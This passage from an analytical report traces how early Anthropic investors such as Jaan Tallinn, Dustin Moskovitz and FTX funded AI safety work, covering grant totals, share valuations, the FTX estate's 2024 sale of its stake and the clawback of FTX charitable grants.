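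*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorted the 89 recipients by their website descriptions and found that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The AI share would be about $29.5 million, but it includes journalism and policy as well as technical research. The figure for technical safety research alone would be much lower.

Earlier rounds also mixed AI safety with other causes. One list from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) shows Tallinn giving $1.27 million to Redwood Research, a laboratory that works on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* lists $524,000 for the AI safety group FAR and $437,000 for the Center for Election Science, which promotes alternative voting methods. For 2026 the fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million or more, with about 30% going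 to new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so the proportion going to AI may fall.

Totals from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) don't reliably show how much Tallinn himself gave, because some rounds had several funders and some included grants that others had organised. The second round of 2023 totalled $21.3 million, including $9.6 million in grants arranged by a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants. Tallinn asked for those grants to be included, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

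Tallinn also backed a research fund of more than $10 million, set up in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into it too. The amount he gave is not public.

Tallinn does not seem to have published a report for 2025. He had made more than $4 million in grants that year by the end of March, some of which may overlap with the SFF round. Adding the round to his earlier total gives roughly $170 million to $180 million for 2020 to 2025.

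### Cryptocurrency or AI shares

The best evidence on where the money came from dates from 2020, when Tallinn told Kahn that he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. He was explaining an odd donation to Faculty, a London AI company in which his investment firm owned just under 9%. He had given Faculty 350 ether in January 2018, then worth about $434,000, and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, then worth about $316,000, for research on making AI systems fair, private, robust and explainable. He gave the coins themselves to avoid capital gains tax.

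The pledge is less direct evidence for the same conclusion. A pledge measured in ether doesn't have to be paid in ether, but it would have been reckless for someone whose money was mostly in company shares. It is safer for someone who owns a lot of ether, because his wealth rises and falls with what he owes.

AI shares could have supplied very little of the $144 million. Tallinn received a few million dollars from DeepMind, less than 5% of that total, six years before the pledge began. Anthropic did not exist in 2020, and for the rest of the period it was a private company whose shares were hard to sell. Some of the money may have come from Skype or other start-ups, so the exact split can't be determined, but cryptocurrency very probably supplied most of it and AI shares almost none. Tallinn's grants so far should therefore not count as recycled AI returns.

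Anthropic could still have affected Tallinn's giving indirectly, since the rising value of his shares may have made him more willing to give away other assets. That effect is limited, because he pledged the minimum before he could have owned any Anthropic shares. He exceeded the minimum by about $40 million from 2021 to 2024, and in 2025, after the pledge had ended, he supported a round of up to $35 million. Even if his Anthropic shares prompted all of this extra giving, which is unlikely, it comes to about $75 million.

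Semafor attributes Tallinn's AI investments to his Skype fortune, but if most of his wealth was in cryptocurrency by 2020, he could well have used cryptocurrency to fund his purchase of Anthropic shares in 2021.

### "Plan A failed"

Tallinn's original plan was to invest in AI companies early and steer them towards safety from the inside. By 2023 he had concluded that this had not worked.

An open letter prompted the verdict. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded, called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that the company does not sign petitions as a matter of policy. Tallinn took a harsher view, saying that people who were worried in private were avoiding any public step that would deal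 with the problem.

A missing signature is weak evidence on its own, because a company might refuse to sign petitions and still listen to its investors. Tallinn thought Anthropic was more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, and he credited it with holding back its chatbot, Claude, when it could have released it much earlier. If Plan A meant backing a company more careful than its rivals, it had arguably succeeded, although the founders' own convictions probably explain most of that care.

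More fundamentally, Tallinn thought Anthropic, OpenAI and the others were moving so fast that even conscientious developers could no longer keep AI under control. He said he was "not sure if anyone should be" doing this work. A shareholder with a few percent of one company could not fix that, however well the company treated him. Tallinn instead proposed that governments legally limit the computing power anyone could use to train a new model.

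### The call to stop training

In December 2026, little more than two weeks after the listing, Tallinn went further and told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" unless people kept AI under their control. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports his reasoning that AI's abilities are growing exponentially because AI now helps to build more AI. He said "that process needs to stop", but that people could go on using the current models during a moratorium. He described the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction.

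The new demand is broader than the limit he wanted in 2023, and a limit on computing power may now be too weak. Dina also reports that an Anthropic co-founder disclosed the same week that most of the 2026 Claude models had used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order had required companies to report their training runs. A cap at that level would have allowed most of those models.

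Tallinn wanted the training to stop, while Anthropic's leaders were discussing how to measure progress in order to restrain it. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text before the later stage of training that teaches it skills such as coding. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that this measure misses what a model gains in that later stage and that a laboratory could make a model's score look worse without weakening the model. A cap on that measure alone would also push companies towards more of the later training, which he thinks may be the riskier kind.

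The BBC noted that some people dismiss the industry's calls for regulation as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead. Tallinn's shares expose him to that suspicion. A moratorium that left existing models on the market would let Anthropic keep selling Claude while preventing newcomers from training anything better. But buyers valued the company at $1.5 trillion because they expected it to grow, and much of that growth depends on models it has not yet trained. A halt would probably cost Tallinn billions of dollars, which is some reason to believe that his support for one is sincere.

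## Dustin Moskovitz and the other safety-minded backers of Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz has funded more AI safety work than any other investor in Anthropic's 2021 round, which Tallinn led. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, had already been funding the field for about six years by then. The organisation that advises them expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Almost all of the couple's giving so far has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. His Anthropic shares went to a nonprofit in early 2025. They were probably worth between $3 billion and $7 billion at the listing price, and there is no public sign that the nonprofit has sold any.

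An EA Forum entry on Anthropic lists three other participants in the round: the Swiss nonprofit Center for Emerging Risk Research, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and James McClave.

### What Moskovitz bought, and why

Moskovitz's part is well documented only for the 2021 round. The EA Forum entry does not list him among the 2022 investors. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page of funding data, also lists him in the May 2023 round, but its list for that round includes FTX's investment arm, and FTX had collapsed six months earlier, so the list probably mixes investors from several rounds.

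Moskovitz does not seem to have said how much he invested or explained the investment in any detail. A November 2025 Forbes profile of the couple traces their interest in AI to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out where a donation does the most good. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to focus closely on safety when the couple backed them.

Tuna has given fuller reasons, though for the couple's grants and not for his shares. She compares AI with nuclear power, where she thinks early accidents led to American rules so strict that the industry stalled for decades. Better rules at the start, in her view, could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. Someone with this view wants AI to succeed and would see no contradiction in owning part of an AI company while funding work on AI's dangers. According to Click2Houston's *Billionaire Cari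 Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free* (2025), she accepts that bias and lost jobs deserve attention, but the couple's grantmakers concentrate on what they consider the biggest risks, such as an autonomous system that designs a deadly new pathogen.

The couple's earlier grant to OpenAI is further evidence that safety was a motive. In 2017 their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a little-known nonprofit with a safety mission. Because the money was a grant, they received no shares and had no prospect of profit. Forbes reports that they own no OpenAI shares now. The Anthropic purchase, unlike the grant, gave Moskovitz a stake that could later pay for other grants.

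Moskovitz had one indirect connection to Anthropic's board. Luke Muehlhauser, the director Tallinn had argued for, worked at Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz and Tuna funded. There is no evidence that Muehlhauser acted for Moskovitz.

### The nonprofit that received the shares

Forbes reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, "worth an estimated $500 million", into a "non-profit vehicle" in early 2025. Tuna said they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest." After the transfer, Moskovitz no longer gains personally if Anthropic's share price rises, although the nonprofit would still have more to spend.

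Forbes does not name the vehicle but describes the couple's foundation separately, so the shares may have gone to a new charity or into a donor-advised fund. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, adds only that the vehicle will reinvest its returns. If it is a charity, as seems likely, Moskovitz cannot take the shares back. But the couple do not seem to have published any rules for the money, and nothing public reserves it for AI safety. It could equally go to malaria prevention, and the largest part of their giving so far has gone to global health.

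The shares are now worth far more than $500 million, but how much more depends on the date of that estimate. It could be the stake's value when the couple moved it or when Forbes published the profile. Between those dates, Anthropic's share price more than doubled, from $56.09 in March 2025 to $140.97 in September 2025, according to Forge. Dividing $500 million by each price, and adjusting for the later split, gives two possible share counts.

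| Date of the $500 million estimate | Shares after the split | Share of fully diluted total | Value at listing price ($83) | Value at first close ($97.17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 89 million | 0.5% | $7.4 billion | $8.7 billion |
| November 2025 | 35 million | 0.2% | $2.9 billion | $3.4 billion |

Any published percentage for Moskovitz's stake is a guess. The percentages in the table depend on the $500 million figure, and neither Forbes nor Coacci explains where that figure came from. Moskovitz has not confirmed a percentage, and his holding, like Tallinn's, is too small for Anthropic to have had to disclose it.

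The same share counts give a rough upper limit on what he paid. They equal 3.5 million to 8.9 million shares before the split, which would have cost $40 million to $100 million at the 2023 price of $11.23. Buyers in 2021 presumably paid less per share, so he probably spent less than that.

### From Facebook shares to safety groups

Moskovitz usually funds researchers indirectly. He and Tuna first give the money to Good Ventures, the foundation they started in 2011, or to donor-advised funds. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. A separate organisation, Coefficient Giving, looks for and investigates projects and recommends almost all of the grants. The foundation or fund then pays the recipient.

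Coefficient grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. It became independent as Open Philanthropy in 2017 and took its present name in November 2025, partly to attract other donors. Tuna chairs the organisation. Moskovitz sits on its board and the couple are its main funders, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*.

Coefficient Giving has published two sets of yearly figures for its AI safety work. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the broader set, which covers technical safety, security and field-building (training people and setting up organisations). The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives the narrower set, which covers the technical safety team's grants.

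| Year | Technical safety, security and field-building | Technical safety team only |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million |
| 2026 | More than $1 billion expected | No total yet |

The technical team more than tripled its giving in 2025 after inviting researchers to apply for grants in a list of priority areas. It made more than 200 grants that year. In the March 2026 letter, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, still warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. It did rise dramatically, and in August alone the organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

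Some of these commitments cover several years, so safety groups will probably receive well below the headline figure in 2026. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three.

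The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, puts Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 at about $400 million, which is higher than Coefficient's own figure. That total is the sum of public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one of which also covers other catastrophic risks. Even by its own figure, Coefficient gave nearly six times as much as the next funder on the bulletin's list, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, which directed about $60 million.

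### How much of it came from Facebook

The Facebook fortune paid for most of this. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Open Philanthropy began as a way to give that fortune away and funded AI safety before Anthropic existed. Its AI safety grants date from 2015. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts the organisation's giving to all causes at $7 billion, most of it from the couple. The Next Web calls the Facebook fortune's share overwhelming. Moskovitz also owns part of Asana, the software company he founded next, but Coacci values the whole company at only about $3 billion.

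Coefficient does not separate the couple's money from other donors' in its AI safety funding. In 2025 other donors supplied a little over $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed to all causes. Even if all the other donors' money had gone to AI safety, the couple would still have supplied roughly $150 million of the $351 million. The couple's share was very probably much higher, because the other donors helped start large funds for different purposes, one to reduce lead poisoning and another to promote economic growth.

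Probably none of the $519 million that Coefficient committed in 2024 and 2025 came from Anthropic shares. Moskovitz or the nonprofit could have sold some privately, but neither has reported a sale, and the couple had ample money from elsewhere. The source of the 2026 money will be harder to identify because Coefficient now also advises Anthropic staff on their giving.

The listing affected Coefficient's grants before it took place. Coefficient spent faster in 2026 partly because of the prospect of a wave of new donations, funded by profits from AI companies, to the causes it supports. It wanted safety groups to hire and expand first, with money from the Facebook fortune, so that they could use the new donations well.

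### What the Anthropic shares could add

If the nonprofit divides its money as Coefficient does, AI safety might get between a third and a half. AI safety received roughly that share of Coefficient's giving in 2025 and would receive a similar share in 2026, when Semafor expects Coefficient's giving to all causes to reach $2 billion. At the listing price, the stake would then provide between $1 billion and $3.7 billion for AI safety, or less if the share price falls.

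It is less clear that safety groups would otherwise have gone without this money. Forbes put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in November 2025 and the foundation's assets at about $10 billion more. Together these would cover $2 billion a year for about ten years, even if they earned nothing and no one else gave. The couple already intended to give nearly all of it away. Coefficient has also said that staff time is the main limit on its work, and a few billion dollars more would not remove that limit, at least not quickly.

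Coefficient also thinks that the money is needed soon. The head of its AI safety grantmaking believes that AI could transform the world within a few years, and argues that because organisations need time to hire and plan, "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years." In the earlier formula, this means d is below 1 even for a short wait. If that is right, the couple's Facebook money can cover most of the years that matter, and the Anthropic shares may be worth much less to AI safety than their price.

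Berger's letter offers some support for the opposite view. He writes that funding still falls well short of the good opportunities across Coefficient's causes, and that Good Ventures is eager to give faster. A larger fortune would make it easier to spend heavily now without worrying about later years. The shares would also matter more if AI develops slowly, because the couple would then have to fund the field for decades.

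Berger's letter is also relevant to Moskovitz's decision to invest in 2021. Berger's best example of an early grant is the $250,000 that went in 2019 to a student side project with five participants and no full-time staff. The project became MATS, a training programme that now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people. MATS reports that more than 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. A few more grants like that might have done more good than a profitable investment. But Berger chose the example because it succeeded, so it makes early grants look better than they were on average, just as Anthropic does for early investments. He also says that a shortage of talented people and of clear ideas held the field back at first. Moskovitz was rich enough to buy the Anthropic shares and still give away the same amount, so the purchase probably did not displace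 any grants.

### The Center for Emerging Risk Research

The nonprofit that invested alongside Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, took part in Anthropic's first two rounds. Ruairi Donnelly, Jonas Vollmer, David Althaus and Daniel Kestenholz founded it in Switzerland in 2019. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and is now Macroscopic Ventures.

Its stated purpose was to improve the quality of life of future generations, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. Its focus has since become more specific. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* describes work on preventing catastrophic conflict, keeping powerful AI away from malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. Much of this concerns harm that people or AI systems might do to one another even if each AI does what its developer intended. Tallinn's concern is somewhat different, since he mainly fears losing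 control of the technology.

When the Center bought the shares, concern about AI was clearly one of its reasons for existing. In May 2021, the month Anthropic announced its first round, the Center committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. Four months later it promised $3 million for a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory on the same subject. It is not publicly known whether the Center bought Anthropic shares to influence the company or simply to earn money for such grants.

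The size of its stake isn't either. In the 2022 round, it and all the other investors except FTX put in about $80 million combined, and in 2021 it contributed part of the $124 million. Even a small stake would now be valuable, since $1 million invested at the 2023 price would be worth about $74 million at $83 a share. The 2021 shares presumably cost less and returned more.

Macroscopic gave about $30 million in grants in 2025. Its recipients have included the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Institute for Law and AI, and a New York University programme on the minds and moral status of animals and AI systems. The funder bulletin's estimate that it will give $100 million for AI safety in 2026 is probably too high. In Impactpool's *Macroscopic Ventures*, the organisation describes $100 million as the most it would deploy in a year, and that figure covers both grants and investments, including some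 for other causes such as animal welfare.

Those plans hint that its Anthropic shares have done well. The organisation had about $200 million in July 2022, enough to give $30 million a year for some time but only enough for two years at $100 million a year. Its funds have probably grown a good deal since, and Anthropic is an obvious explanation, although the organisation has other investments and has not published its returns on any of them. If it has sold Anthropic shares, some of its recent grants may be the first funded by returns from the company's early rounds. It made its first large grants before the shares had time to rise, so those must have been funded by other money.

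Because Macroscopic is a nonprofit, its founders cannot keep the profit, and whatever it earns must eventually serve its stated purposes. Tallinn has left open what he will do with his own profit. AI safety still has to compete with Macroscopic's other causes for funding.

### Eric Schmidt and James McClave

Schmidt has a weaker claim to be a safety-motivated investor. He and his wife, Wendy, fund Schmidt Sciences, which started a $10 million AI safety research programme and made 27 grants under it. According to the funder bulletin, about $20 million is expected in 2026, but the foundation's wider AI portfolio focuses more on useful applications and on accelerating what AI can do. Schmidt evidently takes the dangers seriously enough to fund research on them, but does not want the technology to slow down. There is no sign that he invested in Anthropic to change its behaviour, or that money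 from his shares funded the grants.

McClave invested in both 2021 and 2022, and does not seem to have explained why. He bought the shares alongside people who feared AI, when few others were interested in the company, but that is not enough to show that he shared their fears.

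## FTX's Anthropic shares and their sale in bankruptcy

Sam Bankman-Fried's companies put $500 million into Anthropic, more than twice as much as all the other investors in its first two funding rounds combined. The money came from customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, who had not agreed to invest it. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its new managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.34 billion to repay its creditors. The same shares were worth about $43 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading. There is no sign that any of the proceeds of the sale reached AI safety work.

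### Whose money it was, and why he invested it

Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019. FTX's customers deposited dollars and cryptocurrencies to trade, and his companies spent billions of dollars of those deposits. Evidence at his fraud trial in October 2023 showed that the money invested in Anthropic also came from customer deposits, according to Techopedia's *FTX Plans to Sell $1.4B Stake in AI Startup Anthropic*. A jury convicted him on seven counts, and he is serving a 25-year sentence.

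The available account of Bankman-Fried's motives is second-hand and dates from five years after the purchase. *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) summarises what The New York Times reported after interviewing him. According to this account, he and Dario Amodei moved in the same circles and both worried about powerful AI, and acquaintances introduced them soon after Amodei left OpenAI. Bankman-Fried was also a prominent supporter of effective altruism, as were Moskovitz and Tuna.

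Bankman-Fried's other purchases make safety look like a weaker motive. FTX held stakes in hundreds of cryptocurrency projects, as well as a stock exchange, a consumer finance app and a biotechnology start-up, so he may not have needed a special reason to buy Anthropic shares. But $500 million was an enormous sum for a laboratory with about 40 staff and no product, and within months FTX's charitable arm was funding AI safety work. Fear of AI was probably part of his motive. Because he was spending other people's money, he had less reason than Tallinn or Moskovitz to ask whether the shares were worth the price.

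The purchase gave him little formal power. FTX's shares carried no votes, according to the cryptocurrency news site cryptonewz (2024), which calls them "class B" shares. The court papers, however, describe them as Series B preferred stock, the kind Anthropic issued in its second funding round. After FTX collapsed, a participant in an EA Forum discussion, *If FTX is liquidated, who ends up controlling Anthropic*, wondered whether a buyer of the stake would get a board seat. Without votes, the stake would have given a buyer very little control. Another participant thought the shares would be very hard to sell for close to what FTX had paid, which turned out to be far too pessimistic.

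### The date and the percentage

Published accounts differ on when FTX invested in Anthropic and how much of the company it bought. FTX's February 2024 motion for court permission to sell the shares resolves most of these differences. According to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet that reported on the motion, an FTX subsidiary called Clifton Bay paid $500 million in October 2021. Anthropic completed the round in April 2022, which is presumably why Techopedia dates the investment to that month.

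FTX's stake in Anthropic fell from 13.56% when the round closed to 7.84% in January 2024. The fall came entirely from dilution, since FTX still held 44,539,240 shares, a figure from *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Dividing that figure by each percentage gives Anthropic's approximate total number of shares on each date. The last column uses the fully diluted total of about 18 billion shares at the listing, divided by ten to undo September's split.

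| | April 2022 | January 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares FTX bought | 44.5 million | 44.5 million | 44.5 million |
| All Anthropic shares, before the split | 328 million | 568 million | about 1.8 billion |
| Percentage | 13.56% | 7.84% | about 2.5% |

Several reports incorrectly state that Bankman-Fried bought 8% of Anthropic for $500 million, combining the 2021 payment with the 2024 percentage. Those figures imply that the company was worth about $6.3 billion when he invested. The correct percentage implies about $3.7 billion, close to the $4 billion that a participant in the EA Forum discussion cited from a news report.

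FTX paid $11.23 a share for its Anthropic stock and sold shares in March 2024 for about $30 each. FTX's *Disclosure Statement for Debtors’ Joint Chapter 11 Plan of Reorganization* (2024), which explained the repayment plan to creditors, describes this as a premium of more than 267% over the purchase price. The sale price was actually 267% of the purchase price, so the premium was 167%. The 267% ratio is consistent with a total cost of $500 million, but not with the $530 million that Techopedia reports.

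Forge's unreliable entry for the 2023 round gives the same $11.23, so Forge may have assigned the second round's price to the wrong year. If so, the multiple of about 74 calculated earlier for someone who bought at the 2023 price would apply to people who bought alongside FTX.

### The buyers

John J. Ray III, a specialist in failed companies, took over FTX on the day it filed for bankruptcy and began turning its assets into cash. FTX first tried to sell its Anthropic shares in June 2023. Potential buyers carried out checks for months, but these stalled and the sale fell through. In February 2024 a Delaware bankruptcy judge, John Dorsey, approved a new procedure that allowed either an auction or private sales.

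The estate agreed on 22 March to sell 29,465,891 shares for $884.1 million, and completed the sale on 8 April. There were 24 buyers, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The estate sold the remaining 15.1 million shares for $452.2 million, which it disclosed in a court filing on 31 May, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankrupt FTX to Earn $800 Million from Anthropic Stake Sale*. The two sales, both at $30 a share, brought in $1.336 billion. The $800 million in BeInCrypto's headline is roughly that total minus what FTX had paid for the shares.

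This table lists the largest purchases that news reports identify and what each would have been worth at the close of the first trading day if the buyer had kept every share.

| Buyer | Paid in 2024 | Value at $97.17 a share |
|---|---|---|
| ATIC Third International Investment, Abu Dhabi | $500 million | $16.2 billion |
| G Squared, a venture capital fund | $135 million | $4.4 billion |
| Jane Street, a trading firm | $100 million | $3.2 billion |
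| Funds managed by Fidelity | about $44 million | $1.4 billion |
| Craig Falls, head of quantitative research at Jane Street | $20 million | $0.6 billion |

ATIC is linked to Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state investment funds. The venture firm HOF Capital and the Ford Foundation, an American charity, also bought shares in March. The table uses the $44 million that Unchained reported for the Fidelity funds. The Block gives $50 million for 1.5 million shares, but at $30 each they would have cost $45 million.

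Jane Street, where Bankman-Fried had once worked, paid about a thirteenth of the $1.34 billion that all the buyers spent. Grigera Naón mistakenly attributes the whole sum to Jane Street. Hussain Sajwani, the chairman of the Dubai property company DAMAC, paid $50 million for shares he now values at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. But at $30 a share, $50 million would have bought a stake worth only about $1.6 billion at the first day's close. He may have bought more shares elsewhere, or the $50 million may leave out part of what he paid.

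Anthropic received none of the $1.336 billion, because these were secondary sales, but it had some say over who bought. It ruled out Saudi investors, citing national security, but was open to other state funds, including Mubadala. No buyer is known to have bought the shares to make AI safer. The Ford Foundation will presumably spend its profit on charitable work, but its best-known cause is inequality, and it does not seem to have set the money aside for AI.

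### Where the money went

The proceeds went into a common pool for FTX's creditors, most of whom were its customers. Some customers argued that shares bought with their deposits should benefit them and not everyone FTX owed. The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic* reports that Andrew Dietderich, a lawyer for the estate, replied at the February hearing that "we're selling the Anthropic shares as we are selling everything", and that all the proceeds were going into mixed accounts. The judge approved the sale after the two sides added wording to protect creditors' rights.

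In May 2024 the estate expected to have about $12.8 billion in cash and to accept roughly $11.2 billion in claims. It forecast that customers would get between 118% and 142% of what FTX had owed them, including interest. But it valued each account at cryptocurrency prices from November 2022, when the market was very low, so many customers would get back much less than their coins were worth by the time of the plan.

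The plan set nothing aside for AI safety. A creditor could have chosen to donate a repayment, but that would have been the creditor's own money, not a recycled return on Bankman-Fried's investment. In the earlier formula, M was about 2.7 and s was zero, so the recycled value was zero.

### What the shares would be worth now

The 44.5 million shares became about 445 million in the September split, assuming each preferred share converted into one ordinary share, as is usual. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, they were worth $43.3 billion, 32 times what the estate received. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) also gives $43.3 billion. Articles from the week before the listing give $30 billion to $35 billion because they use the earlier price range of $70 to $78.

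Most of the increase came long after the sale. The table gives pre-split share prices, and the two for 2025 come from Forge.

| Date | Price per share | Value of FTX's shares |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021, purchase | $11.23 | $0.5 billion |
| March to May 2024, sale | $30 | $1.3 billion |
| March 2025 | $56.09 | $2.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $140.97 | $6.3 billion |
| May 2026 | about $590 | $26 billion |
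| 18 November 2026, listing price | $830 | $37 billion |
| 19 November 2026, first close | $971.70 | $43.3 billion |

If the estate had waited a year, it would have received about $1.2 billion more. To get close to $43 billion, it would have had to hold the shares for more than two and a half years while its customers waited. Even then, the lock-up would probably have prevented it from selling most of the shares.

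*FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion* (EconoTimes, October 2026) gives a much larger figure, $117.6 billion. That is 7.84% of a $1.5 trillion valuation, before later dilution, as the article states. FTX owned 7.84% in January 2024, when Anthropic had about 568 million shares. The $1.5 trillion valuation covers more than three times as many shares, so the stake would have shrunk to about 2.5% by the listing. It would then have been worth about $37 billion, less than a third of the headline figure.

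AI safety did not lose anything close to $43 billion when the estate sold its Anthropic shares. Had the estate kept them, the gain would have belonged to the estate, and many others had a claim on it before Bankman-Fried did. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, had filed claims of $8.7 billion each for restitution, FTX's unlawful gains and penalties. The US tax authority had claimed $24 billion, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, FTX's law firm in the bankruptcy, and settled for $200 million in cash and $685 million that it could collect only after other creditors. Together, the amounts claimed came to about $50 billion, more than the entire forgone gain.

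The agencies agreed to be paid after customers, or to accept far less than they had claimed, when pressing for more would have taken money from fraud victims. They would have had much less reason to be lenient with an estate with tens of billions of dollars to spare. Customers would surely also have demanded the current value of their coins. If anything had remained for shareholders, prosecutors would probably have tried to seize Bankman-Fried's portion.

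The gain could have reached safety work only if FTX had survived and Bankman-Fried had kept his promises to give his money away. He could then have become the largest AI safety donor by a wide margin. But FTX's survival depended on customers not asking for the deposits he had spent, so safety groups could never have counted on this money.

### Why the estate sold when it did

Bankman-Fried has criticised the sale and the administrators who took over FTX. With hindsight, the administrators sold too early, but whether that was a mistake depends on what they knew in early 2024 and whom they were working for.

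The FTX estate argued in its motion that the prices of young AI companies could swing widely, and that the value of its Anthropic stake had already changed a great deal since the bankruptcy began. It said demand was high, and it wanted to be able to sell quickly while that lasted. It also hoped to sell to investors who wanted more shares than Anthropic was offering in its own funding rounds. According to Unchained, the estate also wanted to avoid further dilution.

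Dilution was the weakest of these reasons. FTX's percentage stake in Anthropic fell by more than two-thirds between January 2024 and the listing, but the value of its shares rose more than thirtyfold.

Creditors had good reason to want the cash. They had been waiting since November 2022, and the plan promised most of them 9% annual interest until the estate paid them. Because they were owed fixed amounts, a large rise in the share price would have brought them little beyond repayment with interest, but a collapse could have left them short. On the estate's May figures, expected cash exceeded expected claims by about $1.6 billion before interest. The March sale alone had supplied $884 million, so full repayment would have been much less secure without the Anthropic money.

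The price seems to have been fair at the time. Blockworks' *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules* cited reports valuing Anthropic at either $15 billion or $18 billion, and the price of $30 a share valued the company at about $17 billion. More than 20 buyers took part, so it is unlikely that any one of them got a secret bargain.

FTX's other investments also suggest that selling was reasonable. The disclosure statement lists a cost and a sale price for four other private holdings: two investments in venture funds, and loans to the finance app Dave and the biotechnology company Helix. Together they cost about $185 million and sold for about $141 million, not counting possible later payments. In 2024, an administrator had no particular reason to expect that the Anthropic stake, already worth nearly three times its cost, would rise another thirtyfold.

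The strongest point in Bankman-Fried's favour is that by February 2024 FTX already expected to repay customers and creditors in full. The estate could perhaps have kept a small part of the shares for a year or two, and even a tenth of the stake would have been worth more at the listing than the estate received for all of it. But keeping shares would have risked the money of people who had already suffered losses from a risk they never agreed to take.

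### The Future Fund and the repayment claims

FTX's charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. The fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They announced that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had already promised.

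Researchers whose grants had been approved but not paid had little hope of getting the money, and some had presumably already left jobs or hired people because they expected it. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding, so Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune probably replaced some of the lost grants.

Groups that had already received FTX grants risked having to repay them, even after spending the money. US bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim gifts that an insolvent company made before it failed. The recipient need not have known about any fraud, because the test is largely whether the company got something of similar value in return, and a donor generally doesn't.

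The estate identified 84 large payments to nonprofits, totalling $158.4 million, and was reviewing another $46.2 million in smaller payments to about 319 recipients. By May 2024 it had recovered $72.8 million from 58 of them, a little over a third of the total. These are some of the settlements that FTX disclosed:

| Recipient | Settlement | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, US and UK | $26.7 million | Effective altruism projects |
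| Stanford University | $5.7 million | Research and teaching |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Research and advocacy on AI risks |
| Ought | $3.5 million | AI tools for reasoning and research |

The Center for AI Safety and Ought, which worked mainly on AI, agreed to return a combined $8.7 million. The full cost to AI safety was certainly higher, because Effective Ventures housed several organisations that supported the field, but the disclosure statement does not break down the payments by cause. The Effective Ventures settlements were larger than Tallinn's total donations in 2022.

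The estate also found $20 million in bank accounts held for the FTX Foundation. FTX companies had supplied all of it, and the foundation's treasurer helped return it. That money could have paid for some of the cancelled grants, but it went to creditors along with the estate's other assets.

Nick Beckstead, who had run the Future Fund, was among the defendants in a separate lawsuit over about $72 million that FTX had put into life sciences companies. The case did not concern the fund's AI grants. Beckstead settled in January 2024 by handing over documents, giving an interview and agreeing to testify if necessary. The disclosure statement mentions no payment by him.

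Anthropic kept the $500 million it had received from FTX in exchange for shares. Those shares gave the estate something valuable to sell and left it with a much weaker case for demanding the cash back. The estate gave up its claims against Anthropic as part of the March 2024 sale. A charity that had already spent its grant on salaries had no shares to offer and had to find the money for a settlement elsewhere.

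## The shares that Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged

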